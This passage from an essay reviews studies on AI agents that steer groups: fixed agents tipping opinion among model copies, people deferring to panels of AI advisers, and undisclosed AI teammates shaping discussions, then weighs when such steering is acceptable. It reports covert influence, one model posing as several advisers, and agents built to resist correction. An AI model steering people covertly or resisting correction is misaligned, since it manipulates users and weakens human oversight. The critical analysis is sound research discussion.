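Two studies from 2026 tested fixed agents in groups that consisted entirely of machines, and reached different conclusions.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a language model a choice between two opinions. At each step, one copy saw everyone else's current choice and chose again, without any memory of earlier steps. Its probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

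P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias. When β is above 1 and h is small enough, a majority for either opinion can last, including the one the group would not reach if it started evenly split.

The team then added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. When agents using Gemma 3 27B chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, 35 fixed agents reversed the majority among the 50 ordinary ones, and it stayed reversed after the fixed agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents had only a temporary effect.

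The tipping point is a ratio of fixed to ordinary agents, not a share of the total. By the team's formula, ten fixed agents can tip 50 ordinary ones if β = 2 and there is no bias. A bias of 0.1 against the fixed agents' opinion raises the number to 15. With a bias above about 0.27, the group returns to its original opinion once the fixed agents leave. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases.

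Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that agents whose beliefs were fixed prevented agreement without persuading the others. He measured how eight small models revised their stated probability that a claim was true after hearing from one peer. He then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, with up to 10% of them fixed at 95% belief in the claim. The fixed agents moved the average belief by at most 15 percentage points, but the proportion of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 10% for Mistral 7B.

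Some of this drop may come from the definition of agreement, which requires a standard deviation below 0.12. If 90% of agents settled on exactly 0.5 and 10% stayed at 0.95, the standard deviation over the whole population would be 0.135, so the run would count as a failure to agree.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Possible opinions | Two | Any probability from 0 to 1 |
| What an agent sees at each update | Everyone's opinion | One neighbour's opinion |
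| Fixed agents per 100 ordinary ones | Up to 60 in the main test | At most 11 |
| Ordinary agents | 50 live copies of a model | Simulated from measured responses |

These differences could explain the conflict. With only two opinions, an agent cannot move partway, and each agent that switches adds to the majority the next one sees. In Dhayalkar's simulation, at least nine in ten encounters were with ordinary agents, and each model also tended to drift up or down by itself. He used at most 11 fixed agents per 100, which would not have tipped the unbiased example above, since that needs 19. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

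Fixed agents in mixed groups may gain influence while reducing agreement, as the stubborn agents did in Chen and colleagues' single test with the shape-description game.

### People facing several AI advisers

People also respond to majorities of AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates with advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate. People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks, and five gave no further benefit. The table shows how people with three advisers reacted when the majority contradicted their first answer.

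| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: unanimous, one dissenter | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84%, 44% | 21%, 60% |
| Reoffending | 56%, 28% | 42%, 75% |
| Dating | 63%, 35% | 32%, 65% |

Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. Three advisers who are each 70% accurate, and whose errors are unrelated, are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. But three copies of one adviser always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A designer who presents one model as several advisers therefore gains influence without giving people more information.

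However, people can give an AI's opinion less weight than their own evidence or another person's opinion. In the first experiment in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026), 60 people chose between two diagnoses for imaginary patients. They saw one symptom and the diagnoses of human and AI clinicians, and knew that each piece of information was 66.7% accurate. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, they gave 1.41 to the symptom, 1.00 to each human diagnosis and 0.87 to each AI diagnosis. A single AI clinician would not usually outweigh the symptom, but two that agreed would, with a combined weight of 1.74.

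### Undisclosed teammates

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested whether AI members could steer a group through their conversational style. The 905 participants worked in groups of three on a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a film plot, which they discussed by text for ten minutes. Some groups included one or two AI members, told either to encourage and build agreement or to question and disagree. Participants did not know that any member might be an AI. Afterwards, they identified 31% of the AI members and mistook 28% of the humans for AI.

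Contrarian AI members reduced psychological safety, which is how safe people feel taking risks, raising problems or asking for help in a group. Compared with all-human groups, it was 0.67 standard deviations lower with one contrarian and 0.88 lower with two. Supportive AI members had no significant effect on it. With one AI in the group, discussion quality was 0.59 standard deviations higher if the AI was supportive and 0.86 lower if it was contrarian. Raters scored the whole conversation, including the AI's messages, so the discussion scores do not show how much the people's own contributions improved or worsened.

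In the survival task, people who had worked with one contrarian AI member improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. The disagreement may not be the cause, since people who had worked with two supportive AI members also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. Both results may have occurred because the AI members knew more about survival. Although their answers were better, people in the group with the contrarian felt less safe to speak.

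### When is steering acceptable?

One argument for steering runs as follows:

1. The members share a goal, and the designer knows what it is.
2. The agent pushes the group towards that goal.
3. The members would agree to the steering if somebody asked them.
4. They can notice and correct the agent's mistakes.
5. Steering that meets these conditions serves the members and leaves them in charge, so it is acceptable.

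**The goal.** The survival task shows how the first premise can fail. The members presumably wanted both a good ranking and a discussion in which they felt safe, but the contrarian improved the ranking and made the discussion feel less safe. Sheng and Paleja also warn that their agent could optimise the task score in ways that go against people's preferences.

In some situations, though, the goal is clear from the structure of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each person gains by defecting. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) uses mathematics and simulations, without human participants, to study bots that reward cooperative neighbours and punish defectors. If everyone has four neighbours and the benefit of cooperating is twice what the cooperator gives up,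 bots must occupy more than a third of the places in the network before cooperation becomes more common than defection. In the simulations, cooperation peaked when bots filled around 40% to 50% of the places. Beyond that, adding bots reduced cooperation because they kept cooperators apart.

A fixed agent influences a group just as strongly when it is wrong, and conformity can keep its error in the group after the agent has left. Language models can also mislead one another without fixed agents. In Dhayalkar's simulations, the populations for four of the eight models ended up believing false claims.

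A defender of steering can answer that the agent only has to be right more often than the group would be without it. Human groups also make mistakes, and those remain if the agent doesn't steer. This is a good answer for a single group whose decisions are easy to reverse. It is weaker when the same model steers thousands of groups, because they may all make the same mistake at once, whereas independent groups would have made different ones.

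Participants in Yan and colleagues' study consented to take part, but not to work with hidden AI members. The researchers told them about the AI afterwards and received no complaints, which is weak evidence that they would have agreed beforehand. It is similarly unclear whether people would agree to an adviser that secretly overstates its confidence.

A team can consent to an agent's role without being told about every intervention. Teams already appoint people to argue against their plans without knowing which objections those people really believe. A team could accept a contrarian AI in the same way, if it knew about the agent's role and could end that role. Disclosure might not remove the benefits. In the experiment, the AI members' effect on discussion quality did not depend on how well people told them apart from humans. But guessing that a teammate is an AI is different from being told,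 and the experiment did not include a group that had been told.

The fourth premise, which concerns correction, conflicts with the source of the agent's power. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent with λ = 1 draws others to its opinion because it never changes that opinion in response to theirs, so they cannot correct it through discussion. Making the agent always give way would not solve this, because people can exploit such an agent, as they did with the helpful bots in the rating game.

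People can correct an agent from outside the discussion by removing it or changing its settings, but they first have to notice the problem, which is hard if they don't know the agent is there. Removing it also works only if they can still recover their original views. If the group records its members' independent judgements before the agent speaks, it can return to them even after the discussion has changed everyone's mind.
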